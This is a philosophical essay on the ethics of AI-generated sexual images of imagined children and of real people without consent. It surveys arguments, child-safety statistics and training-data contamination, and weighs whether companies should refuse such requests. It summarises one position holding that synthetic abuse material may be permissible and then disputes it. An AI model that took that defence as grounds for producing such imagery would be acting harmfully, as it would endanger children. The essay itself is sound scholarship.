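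She also thinks the argument can't easily be adapted to children, because it relies on a culture that already tolerates sexualised images of the group, and in her view American culture has very little tolerance for sexualised images of children. Montefiore and Formosa (2022) are less confident. In *Resisting the Gamer's Dilemma*, they point to the sexualisation of teenage celebrities and the popularity of pornography that makes adult women look childlike.

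Montefiore and Formosa also question whether the reaction is specifically about children. Popular games such as *BioShock* let players kill children, while games about the sexual assault of adults are rare and many countries have banned the best-known one. Perhaps people object to simulated sexual violence in general. Sexual assault is far more common than murder. Australian authorities recorded 27,505 victims of sexual assault in 2020 and 396 victims of homicide. In one survey, 42 per cent of Australians agreed that women commonly use accusations of sexual assault to get back at men. A simulation could reinforce attitudes like that, whereas no comparable prejudice in favour of murder exists. Montefiore and Formosa acknowledge that nobody has shown that simulations have this effect.

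Levy's argument condemns any picture that makes inequality erotic, including many pictures of imagined adults. Patridge notes that ordinary advertising may do more damage of this kind than pornography does, because people see it everywhere. A company that took Levy's argument seriously would have to make its image generator refuse much more than virtual CSAM.

The other is that the harm is cumulative. A single picture on one man's laptop can hardly affect the position of women, so the argument only weakly explains what he does wrong. It applies better to a company, which decides whether to produce millions of such pictures.

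### Expression and character

Ulbricht (2023), in *A Kantian response to the Gamer's Dilemma*, observes that most contributors to the debate argue from what a virtual act expresses. Patridge's proposal is of this type. She asks the reader to imagine arriving at a party where people are playing a game about assaulting children. The players find it funny because it is so transgressive, and are not aroused by it. They invite the reader to play. Patridge asks whether there is a moral reason to refuse, even if playing would harm nobody.

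Patridge compares the game to a racist joke. In her example, someone watching television alone hears a comedian they know to be racist tell a joke meant to demean Black people. Many would say the viewer has a moral reason not to be amused, even though nobody else will ever know. The joke is too closely tied to real contempt for real people to treat as mere play. Patridge thinks the game is similar. It targets its characters because they are children, which is also why real abusers target real children, so a player cannot reasonably insist that it is only a game. She says such imagery loses "interpretive flexibility", meaning some readings of it are no longer reasonable.

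This explains better than Levy's account why it matters that the picture shows children, and it does not depend on predicting behaviour. Its weakness is that flexibility comes in degrees. Montefiore and Formosa compare a story-based game with Nabokov's *Lolita*, whose narrator abuses a girl and tries to charm the reader into excusing him. A reader can follow the story without finding the abuse erotic, and the novel arguably depends on the reader seeing through the narrator. So a work's subject does not by itself determine what the work expresses. Patridge's argument is strongest for pictures whose only plausible purpose is arousal, and it weakens as other purposes become plausible.

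It is also unclear what a picture that nobody else sees could express, or to whom. The lone viewer in Patridge's example sends no message. The viewer's amusement is what seems wrong, and that is a point about the viewer's character.

The philosopher John Danaher made the character argument about sex robots that resemble children, arguing that people who use them either desire real abuse or show a troubling insensitivity to what the robots represent. The philosopher Garry Young distinguishes idle fantasies, which people enjoy without wanting the real thing, from surrogate fantasies, which they enjoy because they want it. On his view, murder in a game is usually an idle fantasy, while someone who seeks out simulated child abuse is more likely to be satisfying a real desire. That would supply the difference Luck was looking for.

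But motives vary, and some players of violent games may well enjoy the thought of killing. Having a desire that one did not choose is also different from acting badly. If the claim is that indulging the fantasy makes a person worse over time, it is an empirical claim and needs evidence that simulated abuse damages character more than simulated murder does. Montefiore and Formosa find no evidence that settles this.

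More recent proposals try to avoid the need for such evidence. Luck himself suggested in 2022 that some wrongs are too grave for anyone to treat lightly, even in play, and that child abuse is one of them but murder, surprisingly, is not. According to Montefiore and Luck's *The repugnant resolution*, Simon Coghlan and Damian Cox hold that it is fitting for a player to feel disgust at himself for committing virtual child abuse, but not for committing virtual murder. Both proposals accurately describe the common reaction, but it is less clear whether they justify it, since self-disgust is fitting only if there was something disgusting about the act, which is the point in dispute.

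### Is it only a matter of taste?

Ali rejects step 1, the claim that players' beliefs divide so neatly. He distinguishes games that tell a story, where the plot can give even a terrible act a purpose, from simulations, which let players do whatever they like. He thinks either act can be permissible in a story and wrong in a simulation. Others, such as Tillson (2018) in *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?*, instead resolve the puzzle by arguing that virtual murder is wrong too.

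An image generator is closer to Ali's simulation. It supplies no plot, and the user decides what the picture shows, so any story that would justify the picture has to come from the user.

Montefiore and Formosa test how much of the puzzle remains once context is considered. They imagine a game with a murder mode and an abuse mode that are equally realistic at each of ten levels. The levels range from little more than an illustrated story to an immersive simulation in which the player has almost complete freedom. Montefiore and Formosa expect players to accept both modes at the lowest levels and reject both at the highest, but to accept only the murder mode at about levels four to six.

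They suspect that this remaining difference reflects convention or taste rather than morality. Games have been about shooting things since *Space Invaders* in 1978, and players who are used to killing enemies extend the same tolerance to killing bystanders. Simulated abuse has not become familiar in this way, because abuse has no legitimate version for a game to start from. People may therefore object to it much as they might refuse to eat insects, without thinking it immoral.

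But their scepticism covers only the middle levels, where the imagery is abstract or the erotic content lies mainly in the story. They accept that something like Levy's argument may succeed against material that is unambiguously pornographic and meant to feed a desire for real abuse. A photorealistic generator would produce pictures near the top of their scale, where they expect people to object to realistic torture and murder as well.

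An image with no victim might still be wrong because it breaks a shared norm. In a 1959 lecture, the British judge Patrick Devlin argued that a common morality holds a society together and that the law may therefore protect it, even against private acts. He was responding to a proposal to decriminalise sex between men, which is a good reason to treat his argument with caution. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that Devlin had no evidence that private departures from sexual convention cause societies to fall apart. Widespread disgust is at most a sign that something may be wrong. People have felt it toward harmless people too often for it to be a sufficient argument by itself.

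### The case for permitting some of it

Moen and Sterri (2018), in *Pedophilia and Computer-Generated Child Pornography*, give the fullest defence of the opposing view. They condemn all sexual contact with children because it exposes the child to a high risk of serious harm. They argue that a computer-generated figure cannot be harmed, so using such material can be morally permissible for people who are sexually attracted to children. They consider two objections.

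One argument, from Danaher, is that using the material shows bad character. Moen and Sterri are willing to grant that it does for most people. But they reply that people do not choose to be attracted to children, and that someone who uses a substitute so as never to approach a child is showing concern for children. This makes a blanket judgment about character hard to defend. They also argue, much less convincingly, that most people with this attraction have no desire to harm children because they do not think of what they want as harmful. The picture still shows the abuse of a child, however the viewer thinks of it, and failing to see this is close to what Danaher meant by insensitivity.

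The other objection is that the material might prompt people to abuse real children. Moen and Sterri read the research as suggesting that access to the material reduces abuse. Their conclusion depends heavily on this reading, which other researchers dispute.

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), by a forensic psychologist and two child-safety specialists, replies directly to Moen and Sterri. It argues that the technology has overtaken their discussion, because users can now tailor material to their own preferences and make it more extreme than anything available in 2018. It also rejects the comparison with harm reduction for drug users, because a clinic supplies measured doses under supervision, whereas people use image generators alone and without limit. Part of the reply concerns pictures of real children, which Moen and Sterri were not defending, but the point about supervision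 also applies to pictures of imagined children.

The two positions overlap. Moen and Sterri suggest legalising the material "in some form", possibly for people who register with a psychiatrist, though they worry that registration would deter some of those it might help. The 2025 paper does not rule out that a carefully controlled synthetic material, distinct from what people now make with AI, could help some people avoid offending, but it calls for very strong evidence first. Neither paper supports giving the general public a tool that makes such pictures on request.

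In defence of fiction and art, Cecchinato (2023) argues in *Double-standard moralism* that what people imagine through fiction should be judged by different moral standards from real life, although some of it still deserves criticism. Depicting a wrong is also not necessarily wrong. Benn gives the example of photographing war crimes, which is often right. A survivor of childhood abuse may want to draw what happened to her to understand it or to make others believe it, and a rule against the whole subject would silence the people with most reason to speak about it.

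This defence justifies less than its supporters sometimes suggest. It protects work about abuse, which novelists and survivors can usually create without imagery designed to arouse. A generator could therefore help with a picture of a frightened child on a staircase for a memoir's cover and still refuse anything sexual. Some serious works would also be refused, which would be a real loss, but a company that sees only a prompt cannot reliably distinguish them from other requests.

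### Wrong, punishable and refusable

Whether making the image is wrong, whether the state may punish it, and whether a company may refuse to make it are three separate questions. People often argue as if they were one, so that anyone who doubts the image is wrong must want companies to supply it.

To show that making the image is wrong, someone has to defend one of the moral arguments above. Patridge's seems the best for pictures clearly meant to be sexually arousing, but none of the arguments covers every picture that people find objectionable.

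Punishing people for private pictures requires more than showing that the pictures are wrong, since many wrongs, such as betraying a friend's confidence, are not crimes. A government must also show that it has a proper aim and that the benefit justifies searching homes and imprisoning people, some of them by mistake. It needs evidence too, and the American and Canadian courts disagreed mainly about how much. Occasionally a state may have a reason to punish something without having shown that it is wrong in itself. Justice Thomas allowed for this in 2002 if lawful pictures block prosecutions over real ones.

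A company is *permitted* to refuse because nobody has a right to have it make a particular picture, and because declining breaks no promise and treats no customer unfairly. A human illustrator may likewise turn down a commission because it disgusts her, without having to explain how it would do harm. Mill similarly thought that people are free to avoid someone whose private conduct they dislike, provided they do not set out to oppress him. So even if Montefiore and Formosa are right that part of the common reaction is only taste, taste is a sufficient reason for a company to decline.

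It takes a little more to show that a company *should* refuse, but still less than it takes to justify punishment. The company has to choose a rule for millions of requests from people it knows nothing about. It does not need to decide whether Levy, Patridge or Danaher is right. It has enough reason to refuse because each of them might be right, the possible harm to real children is grave, and few users lose anything of value. Moen and Sterri's position is compatible with this, because a general-purpose generator offers nothing like the controlled access they have in mind. Even so, *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, co-written by a former head of child safety at Google, mentions anecdotal reports of friction inside technology firms, where some staff give sexual images of fictional minors a lower priority because they see them as less harmful or worry about free expression. Those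 may be reasonable grounds for investigating cases with real victims first, but they are poor grounds for supplying the images.

The same reasoning gives a different result for a nude picture of an invented adult. The picture involves no child, and it need not make inequality erotic. A company may still refuse it, for the sake of its reputation or its other customers, but it is much harder to argue that the company should.

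A serious objection to making refusal this easy to justify is that customers may have nowhere else to go. The illustrator's freedom to decline is harmless because the customer can go to another illustrator. But if a handful of companies make most of the world's synthetic images and all refuse the same things, the result can resemble censorship without the courts, published laws or elections that restrain a government. This could happen without a conspiracy if the companies all fear the same bad publicity. Mill worried about this kind of pressure as much as about the police, and wrote that people need protection against "the tyranny of the prevailing opinion".

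A refusal doesn't destroy existing pictures or send anyone to prison, and people can still draw, hire an artist or run an open-weight model at home. But these alternatives take skill, money or equipment, and they become less adequate as ordinary illustration moves to a few services. The more of the market a company controls, the more its refusals need the kind of justification people expect from a state, including published rules and a way to appeal.

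The strength of the objection also depends on what the companies refuse. It is strong against a shared refusal to draw politicians or war, and fairly strong against a shared refusal to draw nude adults, which artists have always done. It is weak against a shared refusal to make sexual images of children, because so few people have a good reason to want them. That refusal causes problems when companies enforce it with a classifier that also blocks the survivor's book cover or a portrait of a young-looking adult.

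## Do images of imagined children lead to harm to real children?

Sexual images of imagined children could harm real children in at least five ways. They could make viewers more likely to abuse a child, help abusers groom one, sustain the trade in real abuse images, or waste investigators' time. The generator may also have been trained on pictures of real abuse. The evidence differs for each risk, and some arise only if an image looks real or its maker shares it.

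### The user's own behaviour

Many people fear that such images lead to abuse, while Moen and Sterri think they more often substitute for it. The images could have different effects on different people, and the net effect matters for policy.

Most of the data concern people caught with images of real children. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Sentencing of Child Pornography* (2021) covers 1,340 people sentenced in fiscal year 2019 for possessing, receiving or distributing CSAM. It found that 48 per cent had committed another sexual offence before or alongside the current one. That figure includes earlier image offences and attempts to entice "children" who were really undercover officers. The share with a contact offence against a minor was 29.3 per cent, counting allegations and attempts, and 11.1 per cent had been convicted of one.

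Samples of convicted people can't show that images cause abuse. If a child reports abuse, police may search the suspect's computer and find images, so abusers are more likely than other viewers to end up in the sample. Suppose 1,000 men view CSAM and 50 of them have abused a child. If police catch 30 of those 50 but only 30 of the other 950, half of the convicted men will be abusers, although only one viewer in twenty is. Some men also abused a child before they viewed any images, and a sexual interest in children could lead to both. Researchers would need to compare viewers with people who have the same sexual interest but don't view images, and such people rarely come to anyone's attention.

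Following people after release avoids some of these problems but has others. The Commission tracked 1,093 people who left prison or began probation in 2015. Within three years, police had rearrested 4.3 per cent of them for a sex offence, and 1.3 per cent for one involving contact. But arrests miss abuse that nobody reports. These people were also under supervision, for a median term of ten years, and risked going back to prison if they used such images again, so their rearrest rates are a poor guide to what people do when the images are freely available.

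Most of the wider research the Commission reviewed in 2012 suggested that viewing CSAM did not cause further sexual offences in people without other risk factors, mainly antisocial traits and deviant sexual beliefs. It also suggested that viewing did not make offences against children less likely, which counts against Moen and Sterri's argument. People who described their own viewing as preventive were less likely to take responsibility for their actions. This complicates any clinical use of synthetic material, because a therapist could not easily tell patients it helps from patients who are making excuses.

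All these people had used images of real children, so applying the findings to someone who uses only images of imagined children requires a further assumption.

Comparisons of whole countries before and after a change in the law don't depend on who gets caught. People who believe that child pornography substitutes for abuse often cite the Czech Republic. Its communist government banned all pornography until 1989. Pornography then became widely available, and for nearly two decades even possessing child pornography was not a crime. Reported child sexual abuse immediately fell sharply, rose to peaks in 1995 and 1998, then fell again, while robbery and non-sexual murder became more common. The researchers who analysed the police figures saw a similar pattern in Denmark and Japan. They concluded that the material acts as a substitute for abuse, and that artificial images might do so without involving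 real children.

The figures cannot support so strong a conclusion. The political system changed in 1989, and reported abuse had already been falling since the early 1970s. The researchers also did not know how many people used sexual images of children. They relied on magazine sales and household internet access, which reflect the availability of pornography in general. They attributed the peaks of the 1990s to a government campaign against child prostitution. That may be right, but an equally local cause could explain the falls. At most, the Czech record makes it unlikely that legal access quickly leads to a large rise in reported abuse.

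Image generators let users ask for exactly what they want, which these studies could not cover. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, reports in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that 23 per cent of the AI images it confirmed in 2025 were in the most severe legal category, compared with 15 per cent of other images. The AI images were also more likely to be in the least severe category, at 64 per cent compared with 50 per cent. The IWF believes that viewing AI images can increase the risk of contact abuse, but its figures don't measure what viewers go on to do.

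If images do affect behaviour, drawings could do so as well as photorealistic pictures, and sharing would make no difference. This question is therefore the most important of the five for someone who makes images alone at home. It is also very hard to answer. A randomised trial would help, but no ethics board would approve one.

### Grooming

An abuser may show sexual pictures to a child to make abuse seem normal. A cartoon could be as effective as a photograph. This harm requires the child to see the image, so an image that its maker keeps private cannot cause it.

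It is unclear how often this happens. Of the 1,340 people in the Sentencing Commission's study, 93 (6.9 per cent) had sent pornography to a minor. The 93 include people who sent adult pornography or sent material to undercover officers, and the Commission did not record how much of the material was meant for grooming.

The *2025 CyberTipline Report* from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) counts 1.4 million reports of online enticement in 2025. That was 158 per cent more than in 2024, partly because a new law made companies report it. The total does not show how many cases involved synthetic images. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* describes two ways offenders use AI to approach children, which are creating fake social media accounts and blackmailing a child with a fabricated sexual image of that child. Neither requires a sexual image of an imagined child. A fake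 account may need only an ordinary portrait of an invented teenager, which most generators will draw. Refusing to generate virtual CSAM would therefore deprive groomers of only one of their many tools, which is probably not the one they need most.

### The market for real abuse images

In 2002 the US Supreme Court predicted that virtual images would drive out real ones, but it was thinking of commercial producers. Most people sentenced in federal court for child abuse images do not buy from such producers. The Sentencing Commission found in 2012 that the typical offender got or shared images through free file-sharing programs and made no money from it. File sharing was still the most common method of distribution in 2019. Some members of online groups also made new abuse images to gain access to other people's. Cheap computer-generated images give these members little reason to stop, and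 realistic fakes might give them more to trade. But a person who can generate images may stop looking for real ones.

In 2025 the IWF found subscription sites where customers could generate images from a choice of child models, some clearly based on known abuse victims, so the sites were selling pictures of real children alongside any imagined ones.

So far there is no sign that AI images are displacing real ones. They made up 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025. But this share reveals little about how many new photographs are being made, because old ones keep circulating. Over twenty years, images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC. The number of images online could keep rising even if fewer children were being abused to make them. To test the Court's prediction, researchers would have to count new victims over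 time and separate the effect of AI from that of better detection. The Commission noted in 2012 that research had not yet established whether criminal punishment had affected the market since file sharing began.

This argument applies mainly to realistic images, since few collectors would accept a cartoon in place of a photograph. It also applies mainly to images that are shared, since someone who makes images and keeps them to himself affects the market only if doing so changes his own demand for real ones.

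### Investigators' time

When police receive an image that looks real, they may have to search for the child. If the child does not exist, they have lost time they could have spent on one who does. Worse, they could dismiss a photograph of a real child as synthetic. AI images used to be easier to recognize because they tended to look glossy and airbrushed, but by 2025 IWF analysts were also seeing grainy, badly lit, ordinary-looking ones.

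The published counts are easy to misread, because each includes different things.

| Count | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| NCMEC: AI-related reports, 2025 | 1.5 million | About 1.1 million from Amazon's scans of training data |
| NCMEC: reports of users possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated CSAM, 2025 | Over 182,000 | Real and imagined children, including alterations of existing files |
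| NCMEC: files its staff classed as AI-generated, 2023 to 2025 | Over 158,000 | Images and videos |
| IWF: AI images, 2025 | 4,586 | Realistic images only; the IWF assessed 81 others as illegal but non-photographic |
| IWF: AI images and videos, 2025 | 8,029 | Realistic material only |
| IWF: AI images, first half of 2026 | 6,310 | Images only |

The largest number, 485,000 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025, is the most misleading. It counts reports with the "Generative AI" box ticked, and companies tick that single box for anything from a newly generated image to an old photograph in a training set. Amazon sent 380,000 of the reports, and none of those concerned an AI-generated image. They came from automatic scans of pictures the company had collected to train its models. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how journalists and politicians took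 the total as evidence of a huge number of AI-made images.

Most of the pictures were not CSAM either. Amazon later had people review the 1,098,047 reports it had made from these scans over the whole year. The reviewers confirmed 4,376 and judged the other 99.6 per cent to be false alarms, which the company retracted. Without the retracted reports, NCMEC's total for AI falls from 1.5 million to roughly 400,000, out of about 20 million reports of all kinds.

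Even among the 182,000 reports about users, most concern existing CSAM files rather than newly invented children. In some 145,000, a user had put such a file into an AI tool without a text prompt. Another 30,000 concerned attempts to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a prompt, and about 7,000 concerned generating or possessing it. None of these categories separates imagined children from real ones. NCMEC has identified more than 275 real victims of AI-generated material, many of whom were abused by someone with direct access to them.

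The IWF's numbers are much smaller because its staff assess each image, but they are rising quickly. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, compares the 6,310 images from the first half of 2026 with 4,512 for all of 2025 (the 2025 number is slightly below the one in the IWF's annual data). At that rate, the 2026 total would be nearly three times the 2025 total. Some of the growth may be due to changes in where analysts looked.

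The table has no figure for the hours people spent looking for children who did not exist. The best indirect evidence is that between 2023 and 2025 NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while the companies that sent in reports labelled just over 11,000. The companies could have done that work themselves. A company can also reduce the burden by marking its own output, as Amazon does with an invisible watermark, though this doesn't help with images from generators that don't add one.

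Drawings don't cause this problem, because investigators don't search for cartoon children. A realistic image on a home computer takes up no police time until someone finds it. An image on a company's servers can take up police time sooner, because US companies must report suspected CSAM when they become aware of it. A company that allowed realistic virtual CSAM might have to report its own customers' images, and investigators would then have to work out whether each child was real.

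### Real abuse images in the training data

Image generators learn from large collections of pictures, many of them gathered from the web by software, and some of those pictures show real abuse. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 suspected instances of CSAM in LAION-5B, a public list of links to over five billion captioned images. Outside checks confirmed about 1,000. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on contaminated data from LAION-5B. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the list, took it offline and released a new version in August 2024 with about 2,000 links removed, but this did not change the models people had already downloaded.

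Datasets other than LAION also contain CSAM. Amazon's 4,376 confirmed images came from the public web, and NCMEC received more than 12,000 other reports in 2025 of CSAM in training data. Amazon says it removed its suspect images before training, so a developer that checks its data can deal with much of the problem in advance.

Suspected abuse images made up fewer than one in a million of the images in LAION-5B, and it is hard to know how much they affected the output of models trained on it. The link is much closer when people deliberately train a model on abuse images. According to the IWF, this happens often, and analysts regularly see new images of well-known victims as a result. Many of the pictures made this way show real children, not imagined ones.

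This weakens the claim that no real child is involved, but it does not show that each new image causes harm, because the abuse and the training happened before the user typed a prompt. A survivor may still reasonably object to a company using pictures of her abuse. Generating new images can also cause harm if demand for them leads people to train new models on more abuse images.

The objection applies equally to drawings and to private images, since the same model produces them all. Taken strictly, it also applies to the landscapes the model generates. It is therefore a stronger argument for cleaning the data, or withdrawing a contaminated model, than for refusing any particular picture. It does not apply to a company whose data is clean or to someone drawing by hand.

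### Acting without proof

Research on users' behaviour has not shown the direct connection to abuse that American courts require, though Canadian courts require less. The better-documented harms mostly involve real children or sharing images. A judge deciding whether to imprison someone for a private image of an imagined child should take these gaps in the evidence seriously.

A company deciding what to produce has to act before anyone fills them, and it can only compare the likely results of each choice. Uncertainty doesn't automatically favour refusal here. If Moen and Sterri are right about substitution, a company that refuses is withholding something that would protect some children, so it cannot simply appeal to caution.

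Refusal is still the safer choice for realistic images. Substitution could help only people who already have a sexual interest in children, but a public generator serves everyone, including people whose interest the images might strengthen. Realistic images can also mislead investigators, and no benefit to users offsets that harm. A company can reverse a refusal policy if better evidence appears, but it can't recall images it has already supplied.

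The evidence for refusing sexual drawings of imagined children is weaker. Police don't end up searching for children who do not exist because of these drawings, and the drawings probably have little effect on the trade in real photographs. The remaining concerns are their uncertain effect on users, some risk of grooming, and what the model was trained on. A company can still refuse them for legal and moral reasons that don't depend on the research, but it should not tell the public that research has shown the drawings lead to abuse.

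## What is wrong with a fake sexual image of a real person

Most people agree that nobody should make a sexual image of a real adult without her consent. They agree much less about why, and the reason affects how to judge less obvious cases, such as a cartoon or an image its maker never shows to anyone.

In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman posed the problem with an imaginary case. A woman posts ordinary pictures of herself online. A man uses them to make a pornographic deepfake, a realistic synthetic depiction of a real person. His software guarantees that she will never find out and that nobody else can ever see the result. Öhman thought most people would still say the man had done something wrong. Yet most people see nothing wrong with a private sexual fantasy about someone, even if she would hate to know of it. So three claims that each look reasonable cannot all be true:

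1. Making the deepfake without her consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about her without her consent is normally permissible.
3. If nobody can share or discover the deepfake, there is no moral difference between it and the fantasy.

Most replies dispute the third claim, but the most obvious differences between a deepfake and a daydream don't help much. Effort is a weak distinction because an elaborate fantasy also takes effort, and a generator needs only a click. Öhman could not see why it would matter that a deepfake exists outside the maker's head if nobody could share it.

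*Deepfakes and Sexual Fantasies* (2020), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, objects to the example itself because people can copy and leak any real file. The post questions whether anything very wrong would remain without that danger. This is a fair warning against basing policy on an impossible technology, but the example is still useful because it separates making an image from publishing it, and image generators do the making. According to *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, users put over 600,000 photos through one popular app in its first fifteen days, and the app's role was the same whatever they did with the results.

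Öhman himself answers that the deepfake and the fantasy differ only in their social setting. He concedes that they are morally alike as a private matter between two people. But deepfake pornography is also a practice with its own software, websites and audience, and he argues that this practice helps to reduce women to sexual objects. Sexual fantasies in general are not part of any such system. Benn cites figures that support Öhman's focus on women. In a 2019 analysis, the security company Deeptrace found that 96 per cent of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99 per cent of those used women's faces.

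This explains why a deepfake of an actress might seem worse than one of a powerful male politician, but not why the man would have any complaint at all. In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, the philosopher James Ravi Kirkpatrick imagines a victim who is a rich, straight, white Western man, and expects most people to think that the image wrongs him too. On Öhman's answer, the woman in the picture also has no more reason to object than any other woman, which seems to miss what is personal about her complaint.

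### Harm without deception

In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) first discuss harms to the person shown, including one they call "virtual domination". Users of early deepfake forums casually asked for particular celebrities in particular acts, and the software gave them a likeness that would do whatever they wanted. Rini and Cohen consider this an extreme form of treating a woman as a thing, because it targets someone specific and ignores her will entirely.

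The second harm Rini and Cohen describe is being forced to speak publicly about something the victim had good reason not to discuss. They call this illocutionary harm, from the philosophical term for what a person does in saying something, and argue that it occurs even if everyone accepts the victim's denial. In an old and almost certainly false story, Lyndon Johnson spreads an absurd sexual rumour about an election opponent. Nobody would believe the rumour, but the opponent would have to deny it. A realistic video would put him under even more pressure, because reporters would ask about it and comedians would joke about it until he had to call a press conference.

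The third harm is more speculative. Someone who kept showing a person slightly altered recordings of her own life might make her doubt her memory. Rini and Cohen cite an experiment in which people saw doctored video of themselves cheating in a gambling game. Participants were willing to sign false confessions, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated. This harm has little to do with sex, but the experiment suggests that knowing what they did protects people less against a convincing fake than they might expect.

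Rini and Cohen's account explains well why a published image can harm a woman even if a prominent label says it is fake. The label may prevent false beliefs, but she still has to deal with colleagues who have seen the image. Their account is harder to apply to Öhman's secret image, since the woman has nothing to deny and no memory to doubt. Of the harms they describe, only domination could apply, and Kirkpatrick doubts that it is a harm in this case. The man's attitude may be contemptible, but a woman who never meets him or hears of the image is no worse off.

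### Control over one's appearance to others

Adrienne de Ruiter argued in 2021 that deepfakes are morally suspect but not always wrong. In her view, whether a deepfake is wrong depends on whether the person shown would object to the way they appear, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. She considers the first factor the most distinctive. She argues that people's faces and voices are so closely linked to their identities that everyone should have a right not to appear in convincing digital fakes they would have refused to take part in.

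De Ruiter can easily explain why an actor might enjoy a deepfake that puts him in an old film and be horrified by one that puts him in pornography. Satire is harder for her to explain, because most politicians would refuse to appear in a realistic parody of themselves. Their unwillingness cannot be enough to make a parody wrong, so she has to rely on deception and intent to distinguish parody from abuse.

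Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins (2023) argue that deliberately spreading a false depiction of a woman violates her right not to have others tamper with her social identity. People control what sort of relationship they have with an employer, a parent or a lover by deciding what to reveal to each, and the false depiction interferes with that control. Story and Jenkins think realistic video is especially troubling because viewers find it hard to doubt what they seem to have seen, so a deepfake can do more damage than a written story with the same content.

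They accept that their argument does not cover private images. A man who makes a deepfake and keeps it to himself may start to treat the woman differently, but tampering requires intent, and he may not intend to change anything about her social life. They still find such images worrying, partly because few people could keep a file perfectly secure and most apps probably have a share button, but they do not conclude that making a private deepfake is wrong in itself.

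Kirkpatrick adds an example that is difficult for both theories. An adult performer has published a scene with her full consent. Someone hires a body double, recreates the scene frame by frame and uses software to add the performer's face. The copy gives viewers no false impression of her and reveals nothing private, because she performed and published the same scene herself. She could still reasonably be furious. If her anger is justified, the wrong must involve more than giving people a false or unwanted impression of her.

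### Consent and authority

Benn thinks a fake sexual image is wrong because the person shown did not consent to its being made. Consenting to sex does not mean consenting to being filmed, so a hidden camera in a holiday flat wrongs a couple who choose to have sex there. A sexual image of someone needs separate consent, and Benn argues that this applies to fakes too.

She then gives two ways an image can be "of" someone. It can look like them, or it can have what she calls a material connection to them because it was made from a photograph of them. A blurred photograph of a woman's back is still a photograph of her, even if nobody could recognise her in it. The connection survives editing, since photographers have always retouched their pictures and there is no sharp line between filtering a picture and forging one. So a man who edits a woman's holiday picture to make her look undressed still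 needs her consent, even if he crops out her face. Theories based on reputation or social identity have difficulty explaining why, because no viewer would know who she was.

Benn also denies that people consent when they accept a website's terms of service. Few users read the terms or could realistically refuse them, and she doubts that anyone can give blanket consent in advance to sexual uses of their pictures.

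The material connection is harder to apply when it is weak. Benn grants that using a single pixel of someone's photograph for the skin colour in a sexual image might not require consent, and she leaves open where to draw the line. This is a practical problem for image generators, because developers train them on enormous numbers of photographs. If a weak causal connection were enough to require consent, developers would need it from everyone in the training data before a generator could draw an invented nude. The connection has to mean something closer to using a particular person's picture to make a particular image.

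Kirkpatrick starts from wrongs that do no harm. Someone who sneaks into a house, touches nothing and leaves has still wronged the owner, who had the right to decide who could come in. Kirkpatrick argues that people have the same kind of authority over their faces and voices. He compares a deepfake to a forged cheque. Suppose a woman owes a man £50 and intends to pay. If he steals her chequebook and forges a cheque for £50, he receives only what she owes him, but he has taken a decision that was hers to make. Someone who makes a deepfake similarly "forges" a performance. Labelling it as fake does not make it acceptable, just as admitting to a forgery does not excuse the forgery.

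Like Benn's theory, this one covers both the secret image and the copied scene. It risks covering too much, since people often show pictures of strangers to hairdressers, paint portraits from them and draw rude cartoons of politicians. Kirkpatrick replies that a painter *depicts* someone through the painter's own skill, whereas deepfake software *simulates* the person, using data from her face as raw material. Fantasies are exempt because they stay in the mind, while a deepfake exists independently of its maker's thoughts.

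The distinction between depicting and simulating is doubtful in some cases. If a skilled painter spent a month on a photorealistic nude of a neighbour, the fact that it was painted would probably make no difference to her. Kirkpatrick also acknowledges that some people do not find a secret deepfake wrong, and that this leaves a stalemate. He offers an explanation to people who already share his view and does not claim to have proved it to anyone else.

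### Why it matters that the image is sexual

Räsänen (2026) argues in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn* that lack of consent cannot fully explain why pornographic deepfakes are wrong, and that something about sex must make the difference. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, sought €100,000 in damages over pornographic deepfakes of her. A fake video of her eating an apple would also use her face without her consent, but hardly anyone would think it as bad.

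He thinks this is a problem for people who accept OnlyFans, a website where many people sell sexual pictures and videos of themselves. If sex is special, he argues, they should object to people selling it to strangers online. If it is as ordinary as eating, they cannot explain why a sexual deepfake is so much worse than the one with the apple. He claims only that it is inconsistent to accept sex work and condemn sexual deepfakes, and is not defending deepfakes or attacking sex work. He adapts his argument from one that David Benatar made in 2002 about casual sex and rape.

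Räsänen considers several replies. One is that sexual deepfakes might be worse because they damage reputations, but then they would stop being worse in a society that did not shame people for appearing in pornography. Another is that many victims regard sex as private, but that would make a deepfake of an OnlyFans model less wrong than one of Meloni, which he doubts many people believe. The philosopher Fiona Woollard has argued that control over one's sexual life matters more than other kinds of control. Räsänen asks why it would, unless sex is special, and says that if it is special, OnlyFans is wrong after all.

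That last step does not follow. Calling sex special could mean that people should keep it private and loving, or that it matters greatly who decides. Only the first would count against OnlyFans. Many people think, for example, that an adult may marry a near-stranger on a television show, and also that forcing someone to marry is far worse than forcing them to join a tennis club. These views are consistent, because a choice can be important even if there is more than one proper way to make it. Räsänen is right, though, that any theory based on consent or authority needs the extra claim that sexual choices are especially important. Without it, Kirkpatrick would have to treat the apple video as the same kind of wrong, even if a less serious one.

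### Six test cases

The table applies the theories to cases that an image generator or a court might face. Where an author does not discuss a case, the entry is an inference from the author's argument. In every row except the first, someone has shared the image.

| Case | Öhman | Rini and Cohen | De Ruiter | Story and Jenkins | Benn | Kirkpatrick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never shared | Wrong only as part of a practice | Domination at most | Unclear | Not clearly wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
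| Clearly labelled fake | Wrong as part of a practice | Wrong | Wrong if she would object | Wrong, perhaps less so | Wrong | Wrong |
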